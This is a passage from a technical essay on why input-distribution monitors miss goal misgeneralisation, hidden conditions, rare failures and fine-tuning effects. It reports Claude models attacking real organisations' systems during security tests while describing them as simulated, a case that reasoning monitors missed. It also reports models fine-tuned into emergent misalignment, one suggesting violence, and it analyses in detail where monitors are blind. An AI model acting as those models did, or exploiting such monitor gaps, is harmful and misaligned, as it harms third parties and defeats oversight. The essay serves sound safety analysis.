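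All the models had the same problems to solve, so a monitor that read only the initial bug reports would have had nothing to detect. The shift was in the histories, which the agents partly wrote themselves. Some of this shift may be harmless, since two competent programmers can go about a task differently. But *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) found a similar problem in the actions. As a small imitator trained on its teacher's runs alone, the gap between their choices in situations the imitator brought about fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. When the teacher and the imitator shared control of the training runs, the gap stayed near 0.10.

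These imitators may be less capable than their teachers, but a competent agent with a wrong goal can cause a shift in the same way. In a small example based on Tree Gridworld, each training run starts with ten trees and lasts four steps, and the agent learns to chop down a tree at every step. The designers want it to stop chopping when six or fewer are left, so that the forest can recover. The agent never has to act with so few trees in training, so its training error is 0. In deployment, the agent no longer learns, and a run lasts 20 steps. Trees grow back too slowly to matter within a run, and not at all once the last one is gone.

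| Step | Trees left | Intended action | Agent's action | Unfamiliar inputs so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 10 to 7 | Chop | Chop | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | Wait | Chop | 1 |
| 6–10 | 5 to 1 | Wait | Chop | 2 to 6 |
| 11 | 0 | Wait | Wait | 7 |
| 12 | 0 | Wait | Wait | 8 |

Suppose the operator uses a sequential monitor like the one Liu and colleagues describe, and sets it to raise an alarm when its winnings reach 20 times the starting stake. If the winnings still equal the stake after step 4 and each unfamiliar input multiplies them by 1.5, they reach 17 times the stake at step 11 and 26 times at step 12. The alarm therefore comes at step 12, two steps after the agent has chopped down the last tree.

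The agent acts wrongly in 6 of the 20 steps, so by the lower bound, the distance between the input distributions must be at least 0.3. The actual distance is 0.8, because 16 of the 20 inputs never occurred in training. But the distance depends only on how often situations occur, so shuffling the 20 steps would change neither the distance nor the error rate. The bound guarantees that the complete record differs from the training data, but not that the difference appears before the damage. It also counts every wrong action equally, so if an agent's only wrong action in 1,000 steps is disastrous, the required distance is still only 0.001.

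A monitor that judges each input separately could raise an alarm at step 5, when six trees are left. The alarm would save the remaining trees if the agent had to wait for the monitor's check before acting. But the monitor would raise the same alarm for an agent with the right goal, which would also reach six trees and then stop.

Timing is also a problem when detecting robot failures. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a failure detector that learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that varies during the task. Their new score, which performed best overall, uses only the robot's observations. They note that in a pick-and-place task, the detector may raise the alarm after the robot has already failed to pick up the object.

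## Failures with no change in the inputs

If the input distribution P(X) stays the same, an input monitor has nothing to detect. The model can still be wrong, either because the correct outputs for those inputs have changed or because it was already making the same errors on the inputs that the operator treats as normal.

### When the right answers change

The designers may change their minds. Suppose a shop trains an assistant to approve refunds up to 60 days after purchase and later shortens the period to 30 days. Customers who haven't heard of the new rule send the same requests as before. If a quarter of the requests concern purchases between 31 and 60 days old, the assistant's error rate jumps from 0 to 25%, though the distribution of requests hasn't changed. The facts can change too. In a recession, a loan applicant with the same income and debts is more likely to default.

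The assistant still pursues the goal the shop trained it to pursue, so its goal is out of date rather than misgeneralised. It would be misgeneralised if the designers had always wanted the assistant to apply the current policy, which it could look up, but it had learned "60 days" as a proxy because the policy never changed during training.

In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) simulated a change in the facts with 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. A simple statistical model learned to predict defaults from the 2008 loans. Four label-free measures then monitored each year from 2009 to 2018. One tracked the model's scores, one tracked six features such as the applicant's income, and two tracked the confidence of its predictions.

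To produce pure concept shift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcome (default or no default) for 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards, and changed nothing else. Reversing 25% of outcomes at random would cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 65%. All four measures were exactly the same as without the reversals in all ten years. Solozobov also added noise to three of the features, once with the true outcomes and once with up to 20% of them reversed. The measures changed with the noise, but the reversals made no difference.

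Solozobov calls this a structural verification rather than a discovery. The program calculates all four measures from the features and a fixed model, so any difference would have meant that the outcomes had leaked into the calculation.

The more instructive part may be what happened without any interference. Lending changed so much after 2008 that two of the four measures exceeded their thresholds in 2009, and all four did from 2012. An operator would have had a permanent alarm, which would have looked the same with and without the concept shift. Meanwhile, the share of loans that ended in default rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. The measures can't show how much of this rise came from different borrowers and how much from a higher risk for the same kind of borrower. (Keeping one model for eleven years is a stress test, since a real lender would retrain it.)

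*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of label-free detectors, but it doesn't measure how they handle failures with no change in the inputs. It reviewed 61 publications, found ten detectors that met its criteria, and ran seven of them on eleven real data streams, including weather and electricity data. Lukats and colleagues could score the detectors directly on only one stream, which contains five known changes. The detector with the best overall score trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from older ones. At its best setting, it missed three of the five changes but scored highest because it raised so few false alarms.

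For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues retrained a classifier after each alarm and measured its accuracy. Frequent alarms usually improved accuracy up to a point, so high accuracy doesn't prove that a detector found real changes. No detector was best on every stream.

Lukats and colleagues state, without testing this, that detectors which use only the features cannot find pure concept shift. They judged most of the artificial data streams in two standard software libraries unsuitable, because many of these streams change only the rule that generates the labels. They built two new streams in which the inputs change as well. Their benchmark therefore compares how well the detectors detect changed inputs, and a high rank is no evidence that a detector would detect a changed labelling rule.

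Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, draw the same boundary around what detectors can find without labels. The practical value of label-free detectors as a warning of changed rules therefore depends on how often the rules and the inputs change together. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, observe that many detectors simply assume that they do, and that nothing guarantees it. Unlabelled data can't settle the question, because the cases that would count against the assumption are exactly the ones that leave no trace in such data. (A later section gives the proof that no other label-free method can close this gap.)

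### Hidden conditions

Often the designers want the same thing as before, but a condition outside the monitor's inputs changes, such as the lamp in the toy version of CoinRun. We can use the lower bound from the previous section to state exactly what the monitor loses.

Suppose a manufacturer's assistant answers customers who ask how to restart their heater. Normally, it should explain how. If the heater is under recall because of a fire risk, it should tell the customer to stop using it. Let X be the customer's message and Z the recall status. Customers don't mention recalls, so the messages look the same either way. As with the lamp, the labelling rule for the message alone averages over the two states of Z, so P(stop|X) is just the probability of a recall. Say this was 1% in training and is 40% in deployment. An assistant that always explains how to restart the heater then goes from a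 1% error rate to 40%. How this looks depends on what the monitor reads:

| | Monitor reads the message | Monitor reads the message and the recall status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between the inputs | 0 | 0.39 |
| Difference between the labelling rules | 0.39 | 0 |
| Type of shift | Pure concept | Covariate |

The same happens for any hidden condition, as long as P(X) and the full rule P(Y|X, Z) stay fixed. If P′ again stands for deployment, the apparent change in the labelling rule is

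P′(Y|X) − P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, z) · [P′(z|X) − P(z|X)]

Since P(Y|X, z) lies between 0 and 1, this can't be larger than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of Z for that X. Averaged over all X, that distance equals the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the pair (X, Z). So the inputs to a monitor that also reads Z change by at least as much as the rule does, whereas a monitor that reads only X misses the change.

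This helps only if somebody has thought of Z. Recording everything the assistant reads may not be enough. Suppose it can consult a list of recalls but learned to skip this step because the list almost never mattered in training. The list then never enters its inputs, so a monitor with complete logs has no record of the recall unless the operator connects it to the list separately. This assistant is a plausible case of goal misgeneralisation, like the agent in the toy case that ignores a message it could open.

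### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

A series of accidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides a real test of this idea. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Each model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. The prompts said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which adds a fourth incident and examines the first three in depth.

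Here Z is whether the systems within the model's reach are real. The model should attack them if they are simulated and stop if they are real. The prompt was the same in both cases, so for a monitor that reads only prompts, this is a pure concept shift.

But the models' inputs also included the results of every action they took, and these revealed the difference through genuine security certificates, the addresses of real websites and the name of a real company. To test how clear these signs were, Anthropic took each result from the run of one model, Claude Mythos 5, and showed it to separate copies of that model without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly identified results as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions, and mostly described them as part of the simulation.

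An internal research model spent longer on the question of whether the internet was real. During that time, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy that received the pieces one at a time. Some of the evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did suggest that the internet was not real.

The incidents were therefore covariate shifts for a monitor that reads the full record. Such a monitor might still not have raised an alarm. Security tests commonly include realistic details, so real systems may not look unusual next to the simulated ones in a reference set. Anthropic found the first three incidents only afterwards, when it searched about 141,000 past runs.

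Anthropic then ran a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts for specific signs of internet access, such as public addresses. The first pass flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed these in a second pass and found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. By then, Anthropic knew which hidden condition to look for, an advantage a general-purpose monitor doesn't have.

Claude Opus 4.7 lacked a different piece of information, which was whether the attack was authorised. Its reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. The prompts did not state which systems were in scope. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A monitor that tracked whether the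 target was real or simulated would have helped the operator notice this incident, but giving the model that information would not have been enough to prevent it.

It is harder to say whether these failures were goal misgeneralisation. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information. In September, it concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness had also contributed. In one experiment, it replayed Mythos 5 from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. When Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made the model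 abandon that route every time, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

The model could recognise the evidence and could stop, which suggests that the problem was not mainly one of capability. The behaviour fits a proxy such as "complete the exercise", which is harmless as long as every target is simulated. A badly specified reward could have produced similar behaviour, but Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more frequent during reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against a reward that directly encouraged it. Anthropic didn't find a definitive cause.

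Reading the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem of hidden conditions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitors relied on that description. They caught the other incidents.

### Faults that were already there in training

A monitor that compares deployment with training can't detect a fault that is equally common in both. Many of these faults come from a wrong reward or wrong labels. Suppose human raters judge a model's answers and, on 8% of questions, prefer an answer that sounds confident but is wrong. A model that learns their preferences perfectly gets a perfect score in training but answers 8% of questions incorrectly, both in training and in deployment. Its training error in the bound from the previous section is 0.08,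 although the designers measured 0.

This is misspecification. The model does what the reward asked for, and the reward asked for the wrong thing, as with the claw that only appeared to grasp the ball. Such a model may also misgeneralise when its inputs change, but the original 8% is not an instance of that. (A model that has learned to seek reward as such is harder to classify, and the section on labels and designed tests returns to it.)

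Goal misgeneralisation can also be present from the start of deployment if the proxy and the intended goal differ only on rare inputs. Suppose they differ on one input in 10,000. The reward correctly penalises the proxy on those inputs, but too rarely for training to remove it. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. At a million requests a day, the deployed model would make about 100 errors daily on these inputs, even with inputs distributed exactly as in training.

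The model did well in training and is competently pursuing a proxy, so it seems reasonable to call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' definition excludes it because the environment hasn't changed and the average reward is still almost perfect. If the rare errors don't follow any goal, they are just ordinary mistakes. An input monitor gives the same result in all of these cases, but the remedies differ. A wrong reward needs correcting. If the reward is correct and the model has learned a proxy that only rarely causes errors, it needs more training examples in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

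The harm from errors can also grow while the error rate stays the same. Suppose a model proposes payments and gets one in 10,000 wrong. These mistakes cost little while a clerk checks every payment, but they cost much more if the company later lets the model make payments directly. P(X), P(Y|X) and the model are all unchanged, so an error rate that was tolerable in training may become too high without any change in the inputs.

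### When the reference set is not the training data

So far, the monitor's reference set has stood in for the training data. In practice, operators may take it from recent traffic instead, either because that is what they have or because they want to know whether anything has changed since last month. There are then three distributions to compare, and total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality:

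TV(training, deployment) ≤ TV(training, reference) + TV(reference, deployment)

The monitor estimates only the last term. When the traffic is stable, this term is 0 even if the training data contained nothing like that traffic.

Half of the ten detectors that Lukats and colleagues describe use a sliding reference set, which follows just behind the newest inputs. After a lasting change, these detectors eventually stop raising alarms even if nobody has fixed the model. A fixed reference set, like the one in Liu and colleagues' monitor, avoids this but can lead to an alarm that never stops, as in the loan example. Lukats and colleagues found that none of the publications they reviewed explains how to choose the size of the reference set so that it represents a stable state.

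The mismatch is especially large after fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The new data may cover a single subject, while users still ask about many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that such training can have surprisingly broad effects, which they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash.

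Later work has reproduced the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside the subject of their fine-tuning.

Domingues and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for judging input monitors. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets that cause the effect and tested them on up to 3,202 items, leaving out any that matched the subject of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour.

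A monitor that reads only prompts cannot distinguish a misaligned model from its control, because both models had the same prompts in fine-tuning and in the test, and differ only because their training data contained different answers. If the operator uses the fine-tuning prompts as the reference set, ordinary questions look unfamiliar and the monitor raises an alarm for both models, whereas with past user traffic as the reference set it raises no alarm for either.

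Domingues and colleagues measure the size of the effect by dividing the rise in misbehaviour after fine-tuning by the largest rise possible, so an increase from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores varied widely, from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral-3-14B's score may partly reflect lost ability, since the model also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8-27B's score may be low because the fine-tuning method left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched. The two most recently released models were the least affected, but the others showed no consistent trend with release date, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

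It is debatable whether emergent misalignment is goal misgeneralisation. In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers in a narrow subject, so bad behaviour within that subject is what they trained for. Its spread to other subjects is a failure of generalisation, but researchers still disagree about whether a single trait explains it. The case is clearer when the training data are harmless. *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues' critique of the evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. About 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers to eight general questions, respectively, were misaligned, although nothing in the data was malicious.

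The reference set matters to an operator mainly as a record of where the model has worked. The general bound also holds with the reference set in place of the training data, as long as the errors on both sides are the current model's. If neither the traffic nor the labelling rule has changed, the deployed model's error rate equals its error rate on the reference set. The operator knows that rate only if somebody has checked the current model's answers to those inputs, so somebody has to check again after fine-tuning.

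## Changes in the inputs that a monitor misses

Even when the input distribution P(X) changes, an input monitor may not raise an alert. The inputs that matter may be too rare, the monitor's score may discard the difference, or, to avoid alerts on harmless changes, the operator may have had to set the threshold too high to catch the harmful change.

### Rare failures

Suppose a new kind of input appears in deployment, the model fails on it, and it makes up one input in 100,000. If the inputs are independent, the probability that n of them include none of the new kind is

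(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/100,000)

This falls to 5% when n = 100,000 · ln 20, or about 300,000, so the operator needs about that many inputs for a 95% chance of receiving at least one. (For any small failure rate r, the number needed is about 3/r.) A service with a million requests a day receives that many in seven hours, but an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day needs ten months.

One such input is enough only if the monitor can recognise it as something that never occurs in normal traffic. A two-sample test compares frequencies in a batch, so the new inputs have to stand out against random variation. Say the test sorts inputs into categories, and the new ones land in a category that already holds 1% of normal traffic. Among n inputs, they add n/100,000 to the expected count. But the count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.01 · 0.99 · n). To keep both the false-alarm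 rate and the chance of missing the shift at 5%, the increase has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which takes 1.1 billion inputs. For other categories, the same calculation gives:

| Share of normal inputs in the same category | Inputs needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 110 million |
| 1% | 1.1 billion |
| 10% | 9.7 billion |
| 50% | 27 billion |

These figures assume that the operator knows the normal frequencies exactly. In practice, the operator estimates them from a reference set, which adds noise. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) describes tests that compare n reference inputs with m recent ones. They multiply the measured difference by nm/(n + m) and compare the result with a threshold. That factor is always smaller than both n and m, so a reference set of a million inputs limits what the tests can detect,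 however much traffic comes in.

Tests that don't use categories face the same problem. A popular one measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions calculated from how similar pairs of inputs are. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the smallest MMD that a test can reliably detect shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs. If a share e of the inputs switches to a new kind, the MMD is proportional to e, so the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to 1/e². Failures that are ten times rarer therefore take a hundred times as many inputs to detect.

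Detecting a change takes even more inputs in the worst case, when the change is spread thinly over many categories. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* that the number of inputs needed to detect a distance ε between two distributions over k categories is on the order of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or k^(1/2)/ε², whichever is larger. With 1,000 categories and a distance of 1/100,000, that is about 300 billion inputs, up to a constant factor.

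Between these extremes, detection depends on how unusual the rare inputs look. Statisticians model this as a sparse mixture, in which most scores follow the usual distribution F and a small share ε follows another distribution G. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) derived the limit of what any test can detect in such a mixture, which depends on how much more likely certain extreme scores are in the mixture than in normal data. A few failing inputs are enough if they score far outside the normal range, but if they score like everything else, the operator needs numbers like those in the lower rows of the table.

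An anomaly score doesn't compare frequencies, but it usually falsely flags 5% of normal inputs. If ten of a day's million inputs were failures, a score that flagged all ten would also flag about 50,000 normal inputs, and a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 flagged inputs per failure.

### What a score leaves out

In another variant of CoinRun, the coin is on the left in half of the training levels and on the right in the other half, and a painted arrow always points to it. The agent learns to follow the arrow. In deployment, the coin is still on the left half of the time and the arrow still points left half of the time, but the two are independent. The agent goes the wrong way in half of the levels, and the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is 0.5, as the lower bound requires. But the coin's position and the arrow's direction each have the same distribution as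 in training, so a monitor that tests them separately has no change to detect.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that such feature-by-feature tests dominate monitoring in industry because they are easy to run and report. They are poorly suited to detecting goal misgeneralisation, which typically appears when two things that occurred together in training no longer do.

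The same argument applies to any monitor that reduces an input X to a score A(X) and uses only that score in later calculations. If the inputs are independent, the monitor's blind spot consists of all shifts that leave the distribution of A(X) unchanged, because it raises alarms at the same rate after such a shift as before.

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, works out how much of a given shift is hidden in this way. The result concerns sequential monitors that bet on the ranks of scores, like the one described earlier, and measures shifts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(P‖T) is the average, over inputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable the input is under P than under T. If P is the normal distribution and T the new one, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

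KL(P‖T) = KL between the two score distributions + average KL among inputs with the same score

The monitor can detect only changes in the score distribution. It misses changes in which inputs receive a given score, because these leave that distribution the same.

Suppose the monitor's score is the coin's position, and the coin is now on the left in 80% of deployment levels, with the arrow still independent of it. The whole shift is 1.32 bits, of which 0.32 bits come from the change in the coin's position and 1 bit from the broken link between the coin and the arrow. The monitor would raise an alarm fairly soon, but only about the coin's position. If the operator investigated that change, found it harmless and added the new levels to the reference set, the alarm would stop and the agent would keep following the arrow.

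Hallberg Szabadváry also showed that a monitor can completely miss a change in images. A simple classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy, and the monitor's score was the classifier's confidence in its most likely answer. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in the test stream with a handwritten letter on which the classifier was about equally confident. The monitor's winnings looked just like those for ordinary digits, although every image was now a letter, for which a digit is never the right answer.

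Letters chosen without regard to their scores set off the alarm quickly. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor using one number per image can miss even a total change of subject, but it doesn't suggest that natural shifts often match the old scores so closely. Rabanser and colleagues had already pointed out that anyone can construct such cases for a test on compressed data, and guessed that they are extremely unlikely unless somebody is trying to cause them. That seems right for a perfect match, but a partial match, as in the arrow example, requires only that the score leave out the relevant feature.

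Some blind spots are harmless because the score ignores only what is irrelevant to the task. An earlier paper, *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), simulated pairs of numbers x and y and tested whether y was still as predictable from x as before. (This test uses the right answers, so it isn't an input monitor.) When the averages of x and y moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the test detected the shift, and its winnings grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When they moved much further, to (20, 10), the test didn't react, because the relationship between x and y hadn't changed. The predictions also remained as reliable and precise as before.

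Combining scores can shrink the blind spot. In the second simulation, adding a score for the distance from the old averages made the shift detectable. But running several tests requires a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall rate of false alarms down, which makes small changes harder to detect. For any one shift, the ideal score is the ratio of the input's probability after the shift to its probability before. This score has no blind spot for that shift, but the operator would have to know the shift in advance to calculate it.

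### Tests on high-dimensional inputs

Testing the raw inputs to avoid the blind spots of scores is also a problem, because even a small image has hundreds or thousands of pixels. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (2025) explains that two distributions can differ in far too many ways when they have so many dimensions.

For some time, researchers believed that MMD tests coped well with many dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced this belief partly to how simulations had been set up. Some researchers had moved the average of one distribution by 1 in every dimension, so each added dimension contained more evidence of the shift. A fairer comparison holds the KL divergence constant as dimensions are added, for example by moving the average in only one dimension.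 In that comparison, the test's power (the probability that it detects a real difference) fell as dimensions were added, with every setting they tried.

The cause is that the MMD itself shrinks. For bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions that differ by one standard deviation in a single dimension, and with the usual setting, Reddi and colleagues obtained

MMD² ≈ 1 / (e · (d + 2))

where e is Euler's number. The value falls from about 0.03 in 10 dimensions to 0.0004 in 1,000, although the KL divergence is the same. The error in estimating it doesn't shrink along with it, so the difference eventually disappears in the noise. Their analysis covers a few simple distributions, and they did not regard it as the final word.

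Rabanser and colleagues measured power on real images that they altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. The most successful method compressed each image to the probabilities a trained classifier gave each class. With 1,000 test images, it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for the same kind of test on raw pixels. Compression discards noise as well as evidence, so it can improve detection even though it makes some shifts undetectable.

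The share of affected images mattered a lot:

| Share of images affected | Detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Even the 10% row is far above the rate in the previous calculation, where one input in 100,000 was affected. Some changes were also hard to detect no matter what share of the inputs they affected. With 10,000 images, the method caught slight noise only 10% of the time, while it caught strong noise every time.

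Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of these results in 2026, with average deviations of 3 to 5 percentage points, and then tried several tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They gave each row an artificial label, flipped some of the labels in the later part of the table, and compared 50 successive stretches of it with a reference set. The tests used the labels along with the other columns, so they had information that an input monitor lacks.

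When many labels changed, a fast version of the MMD test flagged 80.4% of the affected stretches and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When only 0.29% to 0.57% of the labels changed, it flagged none of the affected stretches. The next best test flagged 10% to 17% of them, not much more than its false alarm rate. Each stretch contained about 2.75 million rows, but the reference set had only 100,000, so the test had much less information than the size of the table suggests. Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario only once, so they could not say whether these small changes are undetectable in principle or only with their settings.

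Newer tests are better at detecting particular kinds of change, but no single test is best for all of them. *ASK-NN* (2026) compares a new test with older ones in up to 2,500 dimensions, using 250 samples from each distribution. The new test was the best at detecting a change in spread and remained powerful at every number of dimensions tested, but some older tests were better at detecting a change in the average. An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't use these results to choose a test.

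Changes in real data may be easier to detect than the worst case, since the pixels of natural images depend heavily on each other. For one family of tests, *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) finds that the difficulty depends on the dimension of the region where the data lie, which can be much lower than the number of measurements. Tests that train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones can use this structure. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) found such tests particularly promising for detecting changes in the mix of patients or equipment.

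### Harmless changes

With enough data, a test has the opposite problem and detects changes that make no difference to the model. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three deployed models that forecast sales for retailers. The largest dataset covered about 13.5 million combinations of product and location. Each day, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to compare the models' input features and forecasts with those from training. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values at or below each point. They could also check the forecasts a week later, when the real sales figures arrived.

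Every KS test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice, and forecast accuracy remained stable. The tests were significant because the samples were so large. With 332,000 values on each side, a gap of 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level, and with 13.5 million, a gap of 0.0005 is enough. On one day, the gap between the forecasts in training and in use was 0.065, about twenty times the significance limit for that dataset, yet it made no practical difference to the business.

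Eck and colleagues observed the models for at most a few weeks, and none of them got worse in that time, so we can't tell from their data whether the tests would have given useful warning of a real decline. The data do show that statistical significance is useless as an alarm threshold at this scale, because the alarm would go off constantly.

An operator would naturally set the alarm threshold to tolerate gaps between the reference and current distributions as large as those that harmless changes produce. Suppose this threshold is 0.065 for an input feature. If a share e of the inputs switches to a new kind, the gap can grow by at most e. A kind of input on which the model always fails could therefore make up 6% of the traffic without setting off the alarm on its own. More data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the threshold, not from random variation.

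Many companies have built such a tolerance into their monitoring. According to Ba, the dominant measure in industry is the Population Stability Index (PSI). It adds up (p − q) · ln(p/q) over all categories, where p and q are a category's old and new shares. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more calls for action. If a category grows from 0.1% to 1% of inputs and everything else stays in proportion, the PSI is only 0.02, which counts as little change. But if the model fails on that category, those failures have become ten times as common. In small samples, these thresholds cause false alarms. With ten categories and 100 inputs in each set, Ba's formulas imply an average PSI of 0.18 when nothing has changed.

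Setting the threshold from past data doesn't remove the difficulty. Pullu and colleagues set theirs from 29 stretches of the Trendyol table whose labels they had not changed. One stretch scored about 20 times the average, apparently because it contained ordinary daytime traffic. That stretch largely determined the threshold, which ended up at about 15 times the average score. On the same table, the feature-by-feature KS test flagged every stretch, changed or not. Columns of identification numbers differed between the reference set and the rest of the table, and that difference was more than three times as large as the one Pullu and colleagues had introduced.

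Harmless shifts occur even where researchers have tried to exclude them. Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution, and detected a shift. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right, which did not affect the classifier's performance. In another experiment, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests easily detected this shift, and the classifier again performed well.

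Some methods make the tolerance explicit. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding the subgroups behind a fall in performance. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth reporting, which reduces alarm fatigue, the tendency of people to stop responding after too many pointless alarms. This suits failures whose harm is proportional to their number, but a rare, disastrous failure falls below the minimum size and goes unreported.

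An operator would like a threshold based on a shift's harm instead of its size, but harm can't be determined from the inputs alone, as the next section proves.

### Handing over control

An agent could also monitor its own inputs and hand over control to a person or a simple safe routine whenever they look unfamiliar. It could use, for example, an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal inputs, the autoencoder should reconstruct similar ones well and strange ones badly, so a large error triggers the handover. Checking before each action also avoids the late alarm in the forest example.

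False handovers limit how cautious such an agent can be. If it receives one input per second and the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs, it will make a false handover every 20 seconds on average. To reduce that to one a day, the threshold must flag only about one in 86,000 normal inputs, and it will then also let through anything new that looks no stranger than the rest.

More fundamentally, whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on how someone chooses to represent it. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes this point about monitors that flag inputs of low probability density, even when they know the density perfectly. Suppose a robot handles cubic boxes with sides of up to one metre, and let the density of the side length x be 2x. Very small boxes then have the lowest density and look the most unusual. If the robot records the volume v instead, the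 density becomes (2/3) · v^(−1/3), which is highest for very small boxes, so they look the most typical. The monitor would therefore stop the robot for the smallest boxes if it used side length and for the largest if it used volume, even though either number can be calculated from the other.

Compression adds to the problem because it can discard the details that matter. Suppose a hospital delivery robot learned its routes when no ward was in quarantine. During a power cut, emergency lighting changes every pixel of its camera image, and an autoencoder that works on pixels will probably stop the robot, although it could safely carry on. A quarantine notice on a door changes very few pixels and looks much like the other notices in the corridor, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it almost perfectly and let the robot go in. A network that recognises types of object might correctly ignore the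 lighting but register the notice as just another sign.

The CoinRun agent poses the same difficulty, because a coin in the middle of a level is a familiar object against a familiar background (a later section describes how well detectors did on it). For the handover to work, the representation has to amplify the difference between the proxy and the intended goal and reduce variation that doesn't matter. Designers who know that the coin's position matters can choose such a representation, but they could also just vary the position in training.

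## What the impossibility theorems of domain adaptation prove

After an alarm, the operator wants to know, without paying for labels, whether the model is now making more errors. Machine-learning theorists study a closely related problem called domain adaptation. An algorithm receives labelled examples from one setting and only unlabelled inputs from another, and has to produce a classifier that works in the second. A typical case is a spam filter that learns from one person's mailbox and then has to work on someone else's.

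The labelled examples come from the training distribution and the unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. A monitor without deployment labels has the same data, plus the model itself. It can't determine anything that these data leave undetermined.

### The two theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions guarantee that an algorithm will succeed. Success means that, with enough examples, the algorithm very probably finds a classifier almost as good in deployment as the best one in some chosen class. They considered three assumptions:

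- **Covariate shift:** the labelling rule is the same in training and deployment.
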